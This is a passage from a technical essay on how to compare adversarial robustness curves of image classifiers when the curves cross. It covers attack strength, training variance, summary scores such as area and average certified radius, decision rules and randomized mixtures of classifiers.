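Extra computing time is therefore best spent on the leader's surviving images. Below the crossing that means attacking A harder, and above it B.

The share of errors that the attack misses is unknown, but earlier improvements to the attack give a rough idea of it. When Scionis and colleagues raised the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000, the largest fall in any model's accuracy at the reference size was 0.6 points in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 3.2 in ℓ1. A similar improvement would therefore be unlikely to overturn a two-point lead in ℓ∞, but it could overturn one in ℓ1. This estimate doesn't account for a defence that defeats every attack in the ensemble, so the leader should also be tested with attacks of a different kind, including some that don't use gradients.

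Repeating the same attack is a much weaker check, because an attack can miss the same errors every time. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack gave nearly the same accuracies with four different random seeds, but this shows only that the attack's results are repeatable.

Economists have a similar problem when some people don't answer a survey. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) ranks two distributions using only bounds that allow for the missing answers. If the bounds don't settle the order, it recommends checking how the conclusion changes under plausible assumptions about those answers. An evaluator can do the same by reporting how many missed errors would reverse each classifier's lead.

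### Rejecting a weak candidate early

Under the early-stopping rule of Scionis and colleagues, the evaluator rejects a new candidate if its curve after 4,000 queries is lower everywhere than an established classifier's curve after 12,000. More queries on the candidate can't reverse this result, but a better attack on the established classifier can, since that classifier's curve is also only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Suppose the established classifier hides its gradients, so that the attack ensemble measures 60% at 8/255 when the classifier's true robust accuracy is 10%. The evaluator would reject a candidate with a measured accuracy of 46% and a true accuracy of 45%, and would keep rejecting later candidates until someone attacked the established classifier properly.

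The rule is nevertheless safer than attacking both classifiers briefly. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, I9 leads I2 by 38.2% to 37.8% after 4,000 queries each, but after 12,000 queries I2 leads by 36.1% to 35.7%. Under the rule, the evaluator would reject neither, whichever was the established one, because neither 4,000-query figure is below the other's 12,000-query figure. (Both leads are only four images, so sampling error would leave this pair undecided in any case.)

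The conclusion looks sound for C6 and C9, the example that Scionis and colleagues use. At an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, C6 leads C9 by 307 images in 1,000. To erase that lead, the ensemble must have missed errors on nearly half of the 667 images that C6 still gets right. AutoAttack gives almost the same accuracies, 66.5% for C6 and 35.5% for C9.

### Repeating the training

Random initial weights and the order of the training images make each training run slightly different. This variation matters for a claim that one training method is better than another, but someone choosing between two finished networks can ignore it.

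At a single perturbation size, measured robust accuracy usually varies little between training runs. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each of two methods. The average robust accuracies were 52.6% and 54.91%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.13 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in training. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also found little variation over five seeds.

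*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) used an ℓ0 attack and three runs per method, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points. It concludes that this variation doesn't outweigh the gains from its methods. That holds for the larger gaps, but two versions of its fast method averaged 63.0% and 62.1%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6, so three runs of each are too few to rank them.

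Even small variation can create crossings. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) lists five runs of one method separately, on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have few training images. They are sorted here by ordinary accuracy:

| Run | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.01 | 22.52 |
| 1 | 46.13 | 22.42 |
| 3 | 46.47 | 22.27 |
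| 2 | 46.57 | 22.23 |
| 4 | 46.59 | 22.12 |

The runs' order under attack is exactly the reverse of their order without attack, so the measured curves of all ten pairs cross, even though every run used the same method. Perhaps each run ended at a slightly different balance between accuracy and robustness. The gaps are at most 0.6 points. If the curves of two different methods crossed with gaps this small, the crossing would not be evidence that the methods differ.

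All these studies measured variation at one or two sizes. To support a claim about a crossing, the evaluator needs the whole curve for every run. A simple test is whether every run of one method beats every run of the other at a given size. If the methods were equally good, this would happen, in one direction or the other, less than 1% of the time with five runs of each, 3% with four, and 10% with three. Three runs of each are therefore too few for this test at the 5% level.

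### A procedure with three possible answers

An evaluator can combine these checks and give one of three answers for each part of the range: "A higher", "B higher" or "undecided".

1. Choose the distance and the range before measuring anything.
2. Attack both classifiers on the same images until neither curve falls noticeably with more queries, and store both distances for every image.
3. Calculate the difference curve and its 95% band with the paired bootstrap. Provisionally mark a size "A higher" if the whole band is above zero, "B higher" if it is below zero, and "undecided" otherwise.
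4. Attack the leader harder wherever there is one, using other kinds of attack as well, and recalculate the band. Then move it towards zero by an allowance for errors still missed, such as the largest fall seen when the number of queries tripled. If the band now includes zero, change the answer to "undecided".
5. If certificates are available, use the leader's certified accuracy in place of its attack curve and drop the allowance. A lead that survives this doesn't depend on the strength of the attack.
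6. For a claim about training methods, repeat the measurement with at least four runs of each. Keep an answer only where every run of the leading method is ahead of every run of the other.

The evaluator can report a crossing if the range contains both an "A higher" part and a "B higher" part. The crossing then lies in the undecided stretch between them. If A is higher at small sizes and all larger sizes are undecided, the curves may cross or may only converge.

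"Undecided" doesn't mean that the classifiers are equally robust. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) criticises researchers for a similar mistake, taking a failure to disprove dominance as a guarantee of it. If the result is undecided because the band from step 3 was too wide, the evaluator needs more images. If the lead disappeared in step 4, a stronger attack or a certificate may settle the order. If the runs disagreed in step 6, only more training runs can show whether one method is better on average.

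## What single-number summaries do to crossing curves

Leaderboards and results tables usually have room for only one number per classifier, so researchers condense each robustness curve into a single score. If one classifier dominates the other at every perturbation size that a score takes into account, the usual scores never rank the dominated one higher. If the curves cross, for example because A is higher below 3/255 and B is higher from 4/255, the winner depends on how much weight the score gives to small and large perturbations.

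### The area under the curve is an average distance

On a test set of n inputs, the classifier gets an input with minimal adversarial distance d right at every size below d. The input therefore adds a strip of height 1/n and width d to the region under the curve. Misclassified inputs have a distance of zero and add nothing. The n strips together make up the whole area, which is the sum of the distances divided by n, or the mean distance. If the evaluator stops at a largest size T, each strip stops there too:

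$$\int_0^T \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}[\min(d, T)]$$

In the ten-input example, the areas under the whole curves are 4.4 for A and 5.8 for B, in units of 1/255. Up to T = 4/255, they are 3.2 for A and 2.5 for B. A's advantage in area reaches 0.7 at T = 3/255, stays there until 4/255, and then shrinks to zero at 7.25/255. An evaluator who reports an area doesn't have to choose a reference size but still has to choose a range.

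The choice also matters for real networks. The curves of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255 and 16/255 cross at about 8/255. Joining the published points with straight lines gives these areas, again in units of 1/255:

| Area up to | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| 32/255 | 8.2 | 8.9 |

The second network has the larger area under its curve once the range extends past about 18/255, more than twice the perturbation size at which the curves cross. Its area is larger over the longest range only because that range includes perturbations larger than 16/255.

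### How much credit an input earns

Most of the other scores are also averages over inputs, but they turn distance into credit differently. If a score gives size ε the weight w(ε), then

$$\int_0^\infty w(\varepsilon)\,\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}[W(d)], \qquad W(d) = \int_0^d w(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

and W(d) is the credit for an input with distance d. For the area up to T, credit grows in proportion to distance and stops growing at T. Accuracy at a reference size gives full credit for any distance above that size and none otherwise. At 8/255, a distance of 8.1/255 earns as much as one of 30/255, and a distance of 7.9/255 earns as little as a misclassified image. Average accuracy over a grid of sizes gives one equal portion of credit for each grid size that the distance exceeds.

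These are the results for the ten-input example, with sizes, distances and areas in units of 1/255:

| Score | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| Accuracy at 8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Average accuracy at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 0.64 | 0.58 | A |
| Average accuracy at 0, 2, 4 and 8 | 0.575 | 0.575 | tie |
| Average accuracy at 2, 4 and 8 | 0.47 | 0.53 | B |
| Area up to 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | A |
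| Whole area, or mean distance | 4.4 | 5.8 | B |
| Median distance | 4.5 | 6.5 | B |

The three grid averages give three different results, although the grids differ only in whether they include 0 and 1/255. Grids like these, where each size is double the last, put most of their points at small sizes. Hou and Liu tested at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255), so three of the five points fall in the first quarter of the range. Averaged over those five sizes, their ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 scores 70.6%, and the one trained at 8/255 scores 69.8%. If we instead use the area under the curve over the same range, with straight lines between the points, the one trained at 8/255 leads with 64.9% of the maximum to 64.5%. Both gaps are small, but which network ranks first depends on which summary a paper reports.

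The median distance is the size at which the curve falls to one half. It doesn't depend on how far the other distances are from it, so it is resistant to failed attacks. If an attack found a distance of 40/255 instead of 9/255 for A's most robust input, A's mean would rise from 4.4 to 7.5 and overtake B's, while its median would stay at 4.5. But the median can also stay the same when a classifier does worse on the weaker half of the inputs. B's median would still be 6.5 if B misclassified a fourth input. A classifier that gets fewer than half of the unperturbed inputs right has a median of zero, however robust it is on the inputs it gets right.

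Cinà and colleagues point out that some papers report median perturbation sizes and others report success rates at a fixed budget, which makes their results hard to compare. The two measures can rank the same pair of classifiers differently, as they do for RSE and Convex under BIM at 8/255.

Cinà and colleagues also object to comparing areas across models, because the area depends on accuracy without an attack. The whole area is that accuracy multiplied by the mean distance of the correctly classified inputs, which is 0.9 × 4.9 for A and 0.7 × 8.3 for B. This dependence is a problem when comparing attacks, since an attack shouldn't get credit for errors that the model makes anyway. When comparing classifiers, though, dividing the area by accuracy would create a worse problem, because a classifier could improve its score by misclassifying its most fragile inputs even without an attack. For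 example, if A also misclassified its input with distance 2/255, the mean distance of its remaining correct inputs would rise from 4.9 to 5.25.

### The Defense Optimality Index

The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues compares each model's curve with the best that a pool of models achieves. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool reaches. The curve of these distances is the defense frontier. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier, both measured up to the size at which the frontier reaches zero.

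No model in the pool has a distance beyond that point, so the cap never cuts anything off, and both areas are mean distances. For a model f in a pool M, the index is therefore

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{mean of } d(x; f)}{\text{mean of } \max_{g \in M} d(x; g)}$$

where the means run over the test images. The denominator is the same for every model, so the index ranks models exactly as their mean distances do.

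The frontier affects only the scale of the scores. Suppose A and B from the ten-input example are the whole pool. If the inputs rank in the same order by distance for both models, the frontier has a mean of 6.5, and A scores 0.68 and B 0.89. If B's order is reversed, the mean rises to 8.4, and the scores fall to 0.52 and 0.69. A's score is 76% of B's in both cases. Adding a model to the pool can also lower every model's score without changing the ranking. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the pool, and have released a fixed pool so that later results share a frontier.

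Their main argument for the index is that nobody has to pick a reference size. They also found that its rankings hardly depend on how long the attack runs. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The scores can still change. More queries can only lower C9's measured curve, but its ℓ0 score rises from 60.8 to 64.6 because the frontier falls faster.

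The index's order is stable across query totals, which is reassuring about the attacks. But this isn't a reason to prefer the index to accuracy at a single reference size, because in ℓ∞ the order by that accuracy is also the same at all three totals on both datasets. The stability also doesn't mean that the index's order would stay the same over a different range.

For crossing curves, similar scores can hide large differences. These are the two pairs whose crossings Scionis and colleagues plot:

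| Model | Norm and reference size | Accuracy at that size (%) | Index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C19 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.3 | 59.5 |
| C9 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| I3 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 54.1 | 75.0 |
| I1 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 45.3 | 74.1 |

The two models in each pair have nearly the same index score, although one is about ten points more accurate at the reference size. The other model makes up almost all of that difference, or slightly more than all of it, at other sizes.

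Some of the perturbation sizes the index covers may be too large to include. It gives an extra 1/255 of distance the same credit at 30/255 as at 3/255. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of 25/255 can make people see a different class, so at that size the index may give a classifier credit for keeping a label that is no longer right. This could decide a ranking. Of Ding and colleagues' two networks, the one trained at 16/255 has the larger mean distance only because of perturbations above 16/255. An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring the area only up to a limit chosen beforehand, but then the score again depends on that choice.

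Scionis and colleagues also warn that the area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small or large perturbations, and they advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use. They nevertheless suggest that an evaluator can discard a new model if its area after a short attack is already much smaller than an established model's after a long one. This is riskier than their rule of comparing whole curves. An evaluator who compared areas this way in the ten-input example might discard A, whose area is 4.4 against 5.8, even though A is the better classifier against perturbations below 3/255.

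### The average certified radius

Research on randomized smoothing uses a summary similar to the mean distance, called the average certified radius. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) reported it in *MACER*, which introduced a training method that directly enlarges certified radii. Certified accuracy varies with the radius, they wrote, so two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius. They therefore reported the average certified radius as well as certified accuracy, counting misclassified images as zero. This average equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, by the same argument as before. It is also a lower bound on the mean distance, because a valid certified radius never exceeds the true distance.

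By this measure, MACER beat SmoothAdv, an earlier method that adds adversarial training to smoothing, at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues later found the opposite order at all three:

| σ | MACER, in Zhai and colleagues | SmoothAdv, in Zhai and colleagues | MACER, in Sun and colleagues | SmoothAdv, in Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.529 | 0.544 |
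| 0.50 | 0.726 | 0.709 | 0.680 | 0.684 |
| 1.00 | 0.792 | 0.787 | 0.760 | 0.790 |

Two classifiers can have similar averages even when their curves are far apart. In Zhai and colleagues' results for σ = 0.50, MACER leads SmoothAdv by 66% to 50% at radius 0, the two tie at radius 1.0, and SmoothAdv leads by 29% to 19% at radius 1.5. MACER's average is only about 2% higher.

Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon the average certified radius. They first prove that a classifier that gives every image the same label can achieve an arbitrarily high average. For images of that class, only the number of samples limits the certified radius, and enough samples raise that limit above any given value.

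That takes an impractical number of samples on CIFAR-10, where only a tenth of the images belong to any one class. With σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples, a constant classifier scores only 0.38, below the 0.53 of plain Gaussian training. Increasing σ is an easier way to raise the score, because the radius is also proportional to σ and more noise doesn't hurt a constant classifier. At σ = 2.3 it would score 0.88, while the best trained classifier in the comparison scores 0.844.

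The mean distance has the same weakness, even though it involves no certificates. An ℓ∞ perturbation of an image with values from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1, so if the evaluator measures the area up to that limit, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "truck" has an area of 0.1, or 25.5/255. Ding and colleagues' network trained at 16/255 has an area of 8.9/255 up to 32/255, where its accuracy is only 1.5%, so its whole area can't exceed about 12/255.

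A second argument concerns the number of samples. Sun and colleagues imagine a dataset with two equally common classes and smooth two classifiers with σ = 1. One is constant. The other is right about every image, and its base classifier gives the correct label for 90% of noisy copies. Their average certified radii are:

| Samples per image | Constant classifier | The other classifier |
|---|---|---|
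| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice, and the constant classifier stays ahead from 200 samples on. It certifies 50% of images up to a radius that keeps growing with the number of samples. The other classifier's curve is higher but can never extend beyond 1.28, the radius for a probability of exactly 0.9. With 100,000 samples, the constant classifier scores about 1.9 and the other about 1.3, although the other certifies twice as many images at any radius up to about 1.2.

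Evaluators have reasons to vary the number of samples. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Still, the toy example is extreme, and the two classifiers' scores are within 4% of each other at all three totals in the table. The example proves that the order can depend on the number of samples, but not that this often happens with trained networks.

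### Training for the average

The stronger evidence against the average certified radius is its apparent effect on training methods. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared plain Gaussian training with six other methods, including one of their own, at three noise levels. All six have a higher average certified radius than Gaussian training at every noise level. Yet all six follow the pattern already seen with CAT-RS, starting below Gaussian training and overtaking it by radius 0.75. These are the results for σ = 1, with certified accuracy in per cent:

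| Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 13.1 | 2.3 |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 13.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 13.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 24.9 | 14.2 |
| Sun and colleagues' own | 0.844 | 42.0 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 33.9 | 25.6 | 16.1 |

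Using the median certified radius would reverse the main conclusion. Only Gaussian training would have a median above zero, because it is the only method here that classifies more than half of the images correctly at radius 0.

Sun and colleagues designed their own method to show that a developer can raise the average by concentrating on easy images. They start with Gaussian training and then make three changes:

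1. After 60 or 70 passes through the data, drop the training images that the network usually gets wrong under noise.
2. Show the network the remaining images more often the larger their certified radii are.
3. Replace random noise with noise of the same length that an attack has turned in a harmful direction.

At σ = 1, this discards 42% of the training images and still produces the highest average certified radius in the comparison. Three independent runs gave nearly identical scores.

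However, dropping hard images isn't always the cause of lower accuracy at small radii. At σ = 0.25, that step alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 by only 0.1 points and raised it at every other radius below the ceiling, while the attacked noise alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 4.6 points. At σ = 1, dropping the images lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 4.7 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods represent real progress at large radii, but object that the average makes this look like progress everywhere. They point out that a face recognition system could score well while never learning to recognise certain faces.

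In place of the average, they propose publishing the distribution of pA, the probability that the base classifier gives its most likely label under noise. One model counts as better only if, for every threshold from one half upwards, at least as large a share of its images has a pA above that threshold. With σ fixed, a larger pA always means a larger radius, so this is the certified curve with a different horizontal axis, and curves that cross in one plot also cross in the other. A reader can use the distribution to work out the certified curve for a different number of samples without running the model again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 samples and a 1% error rate requires a pA of at least 0.81. Their own model reaches that on 31.6% of images, so this is its expected certified accuracy with only 100 samples.

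The critique seems to have drawn no direct published reply, and some researchers still use the average. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates how much the average drops when an evaluator takes fewer samples, and notes that the drop depends on how pA is distributed for the model and dataset.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by contrast, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracy radius by radius. They compare their method with Multiscale, an earlier way of varying the noise from image to image. On ImageNet, the certified accuracies in per cent are:

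| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The curves cross twice. With straight lines between the points, dual smoothing has the larger area under its curve up to radius 2.0, at 0.94 against 0.89 for Multiscale. But Multiscale is ahead by eight points at radius 2.0 itself, and a reader who needs protection at that radius could not learn this from the area alone.

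## Choosing a classifier when the curves cross

If the curves cross only outside the range of perturbation sizes that the evaluator fixed beforehand, one classifier is more robust throughout that range, and the evaluator can choose it.

Two curves may also coincide within the range and separate beyond it. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) compares an MNIST network trained with a regulariser that takes little compute with two adversarially trained networks. Up to an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.02, measured relative to the image, the three differ by at most 14 test images. At larger sizes, the regularised network is less robust than the other two. If the range ends at 0.02, the evaluator can choose by training compute, which for adversarial training grows with the number of attack steps per update (40 for one of these networks).

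### What the attacker does with the budget

If the curves do cross inside the range, the choice depends on which sizes attackers will use. A robustness curve never rises, so an attacker who may change an input by up to T, and pays nothing for size, has no reason to use less than T. If a share q of inputs comes from this attacker and the rest arrive unaltered, the classifier's accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,\rho(0) + q\,\rho(T)$$

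However often two curves cross between zero and T, only their heights at the two ends count.

For example, *SORA* compares classifiers trained at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 by different fast methods. N-FGSM gets 61.2% of unperturbed images right, and 29.2% under a ten-step PGD attack of the same size. SORA, the paper's own method, gets 67.7% and 27.1%. N-FGSM is therefore the better choice only if attackers alter more than about three-quarters of all images. *S2O* (2026) compares methods by the sum of ordinary and robust accuracy, which amounts to assuming that attackers alter half of all images and would favor SORA here.

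The break-even share also depends on how much harm errors do. Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are very rare and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable. But if an error on an attacked image does 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary image, N-FGSM is the better choice once about 3% of images come from an attacker. These shares are rough because they rest on a two-point gap under a short attack.

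Perturbation sizes below the largest one matter when the evaluator doesn't know the attacker's limit, or when attackers have different limits. A cost that rises with size doesn't make them matter by itself. An attacker who knows the classifier can find d(x) for each input and use a perturbation of exactly that size. The attack is worthwhile if the perturbation costs less than the error is worth, so the classifier fails on every input whose d(x) is below some break-even size and on no others. That size works like a fixed limit. Costs spread the weight over a range of sizes only if the value of an error varies between attackers or inputs.

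Suppose instead that a separate system detects a perturbation of size ε with probability s(ε), which rises from zero, and blocks whatever it detects. An attacker who uses the smallest perturbation that works on input x, of size d(x), succeeds with probability 1 − s(d(x)). The share of inputs that end safely is the average of s(d), so each distance d gets credit s(d), and the weight on each perturbation size is the rate at which the detection probability rises there.

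In the ten-input example, suppose the probability of detection rises linearly with perturbation size, from zero to one at 5/255. Then 74% of attacks on A and 62% of attacks on B end safely. If detection becomes certain only at 10/255, these fall to 44% for A and 53% for B, so B is the better classifier with this weaker detector.

All this assumes that the attacker can adjust the perturbation size for each input. With the same weak detector, an attacker who must use one size for every input does best with 5/255 against A and 1/255 against B. The safe shares are then 65% for A and 64% for B, so A is narrowly ahead again. No fixed set of weights describes this attacker, because their choice of size depends on the classifier.

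### Weighting the sizes

In the simpler cases, the evaluator can assign a probability to each possible budget and compare the classifiers' average accuracies. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) calls this average "expected robustness". It weights all budgets up to a limit equally, but suggests other weights where the application calls for them. The average equals ordinary accuracy if all the weight is on a budget of zero, and the usual robust accuracy if all the weight is on the limit. The weights are better understood as the evaluator's uncertainty about the attacker's budget. The paper instead describes budgets as drawn at random, which would be an odd way for an attacker to choose them.

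Often the evaluator can't defend any exact weights, but can work out which weights would change the decision. In the results of Risse and colleagues, adversarial training leads KW, the network trained to minimise a provable bound, by 0.05 in robust accuracy at 1/255 and trails it by 0.11 at 4/255. If only these two sizes are possible and p is the weight on 1/255, adversarial training is better when

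$$0.05\,p > 0.11\,(1-p)$$

that is, when p exceeds about 69%. If the larger size is 8/255, where it trails by 0.19, p has to exceed 79%. The published figures have only two decimals, so the first threshold could be anywhere from about 63% to 75%.

An evaluator who is unsure whether p is 40% or 60% therefore doesn't need to decide, because both values lead to choosing KW. Someone who thinks that 80% of attackers will stay at 1/255 should look at the third decimal.

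### The worst case and the largest regret

Evaluators who would rather not assign probabilities can judge each classifier by its worst result in the range. That is always the result at the largest perturbation size, so the rule ignores every other result, including ordinary accuracy. The choice also depends entirely on where the range ends, which is usually the number the evaluator is least sure of.

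Another option is to minimise the largest regret. A classifier's regret at a given size is the gap between its robust accuracy and that of the best available classifier at that size. The evaluator finds the largest gap for each classifier and picks the classifier for which it is smallest. These are the results of three rules for the five networks of Risse and colleagues, at the three published sizes:

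| Network | Average, equal weights | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| AT | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| KW | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| MMR + AT | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

KW is the best choice under every rule, but its largest regret over the whole range could be higher than 0.05, because the published table has no results for unperturbed images or for perturbation sizes between the three it lists.

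The three rules can give different results for A and B in the ten-input example. Over the range from 0 to 5/255, B has the better worst case (0.5 against 0.3), but A has the higher average and the smaller maximum regret (0.2 against 0.3). When the range ends at 8/255, B is better by all three rules.

A drawback of regret is that the order of two classifiers can depend on a third that nobody intends to use. When only adversarial training and MMR-UNIV are compared, their largest regrets are 0.01 and 0.16, so adversarial training ranks first. Adding KW raises these figures to 0.19 and 0.18, which puts MMR-UNIV slightly ahead. An evaluator who drops a candidate, say because it runs too slowly, therefore has to recalculate the regrets.

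### Stochastic dominance

Economists have the same difficulty when they compare two uncertain incomes without knowing exactly how much a person values each extra dollar. They look for orderings that hold for a whole class of people, and the same method works for classifiers with distance in place of income.

When A's robustness curve dominates B's, which economists would call first-order stochastic dominance, A does at least as well as B under every set of weights.

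Second-order dominance asks for less and can hold even when the curves cross. A has it over a range from 0 to R if, for every T up to R,

$$\int_0^T \rho_A(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon \;\ge\; \int_0^T \rho_B(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

with a strict inequality for some T. A then does at least as well as B under every weighting that never increases with size. The reason is that any such weighting is a stack of flat ones, each running from zero up to some T. For example, a weight of 3 up to 2/255 and 1 from there to 7/255 is the sum of a flat weight of 1 up to 7/255 and a flat weight of 2 up to 2/255. A isn't behind under any flat weighting, so it isn't behind under their sum. In economics, the condition picks out the income that everyone prefers who values each extra dollar no more than the last.

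In the ten-input example, these are A's leads in area, in units of 1/255:

| Range from 0 to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's area minus B's | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

If the range ends at 7/255, A scores higher under every non-increasing weighting, even though B's curve is higher from 4/255 onward. Extending the range to 8/255 removes A's second-order dominance. B then scores higher under flat weights, and by a larger margin under weights that increase with perturbation size.

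For many users, the condition also settles the choice between the CIFAR-10 networks that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255 and 16/255. The 8/255 network has the larger area under its curve up to any size below about 18/255. It is therefore the better choice, whatever the exact weights, if the range ends below that size and no budget is more likely than a smaller one. Unattacked images strengthen the case because they add weight at zero, where the 8/255 network leads by 16 points.

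The assumption that the weights never increase is plausible if most attackers are casual and few can make large changes. It is wrong if all attackers use the same tool at its maximum setting, because the weight is then at the upper end of the range.

### Mixing two classifiers

A defender who can't decide between two classifiers may be able to use both, for example by picking one at random, with equal probability, to label each input. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) illustrates why this can help, using a point that an attacker can push across either classifier's decision boundary, but in a different direction for each. The attack always succeeds against either classifier alone, but it fails half the time against the random choice because the attacker has to commit to one direction.

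Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when such mixtures are useful. Suppose the system uses classifier A with probability α and B otherwise, and the attacker knows α but not the outcome of the draw. They prove that the mixture's robust accuracy is never below the weighted average α ρ_A(ε) + (1 − α) ρ_B(ε), because the attacker must use the same perturbation against both classifiers, which can't work better than a separate perturbation for each. This holds at every perturbation size, so the mixture's whole curve lies on or above the weighted average of the two curves.

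To beat both classifiers at a given size, the mixture has to do better than that average. Let r be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool A and can fool B, but not with the same perturbation. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that the mixture beats the better classifier only if

$$r > |\rho_A(\varepsilon) - \rho_B(\varepsilon)|$$

and that the best choice is then a fair coin, with a robust accuracy of (ρ_A + ρ_B + r)/2. Otherwise it is best to use one classifier alone. No other probability is ever the only best one.

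Mixing helps most easily at a crossing, where the two robust accuracies are equal and any positive r lets the mixture beat both classifiers. At 3/255 in the ten-input example, A and B each get six inputs right. If there are two inputs on which each classifier can be fooled but no single perturbation fools both (r = 0.2), choosing between A and B by coin toss raises robust accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7. At 8/255, B leads by 0.3, and the mixture beats B only if r is above 0.3.

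The mixture can still be a sensible compromise at sizes where it isn't the best option. Between 0 and 8/255, A's largest regret is 0.4 and B's is 0.3. Using A with probability 3/7 keeps the mixture within about 0.17 of the better classifier at every size in that range.

In practice r tends to be small, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another. The condition also explains why one defence failed. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved that a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier against certain attackers, and proposed a way to build one, but stronger attacks later broke this defence. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, its second network had no robustness. If the first network has a robust accuracy of 49%, r has to exceed 49% to meet the condition. But r can't exceed 51%, the share of inputs on which the first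 network is vulnerable, so nearly all of those inputs would have to be vulnerable only to separate attacks.

Mixtures of networks that are all robust do better. These are results from Dbouk and Shanbhag for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255:

| System | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 81.0 | 48.7 | 1 |
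| Random draw from four trained independently | 81.0 | 51.4 | 1 |
| Random draw from four trained with BARRE | 83.5 | 52.1 | 1 |
| All four networks of MRBoost, outputs averaged | 85.1 | 52.2 | 4 |

BARRE, their own method, trains the networks one after another, each on attacks against all of them so far. It gains 2.6 points over a single network on unperturbed images and 3.4 under attack. Classification takes no longer, but the developer has to train and store four networks. All of the networks have the same threat model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mixture of two networks with crossing curves would gain.

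Averaging the classifiers' outputs, as MRBoost does, lacks the guarantee that random mixtures have. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that an averaged ensemble can be less robust than its weakest member.

A more basic objection is that the guarantee covers only a single attempt. If the attacker can resubmit the same image and the system tosses a new coin each time, an attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The mixture is then robust on an input only if neither classifier can be fooled on it, so it is no better than the weaker of the two. At 3/255, its robust accuracy could be as low as 0.2. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that defences should avoid randomness where possible, both for this kind of reason and because deterministic defences are easier to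 test. A random mixture suits a system that penalises failed attempts, such as one that locks an account after a failure.

A deterministic mixture avoids repeated draws. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) adds the class probabilities of an accurate network, with weight 1 − α, to those of a robust one, with weight α. In the worst case, an attacker makes the accurate network completely sure of a wrong class, which adds 1 − α to that class. The robust network outweighs this if its lead for the correct class, multiplied by α, is at least as large. The mixture is therefore safe wherever the robust network keeps a lead of at least

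$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

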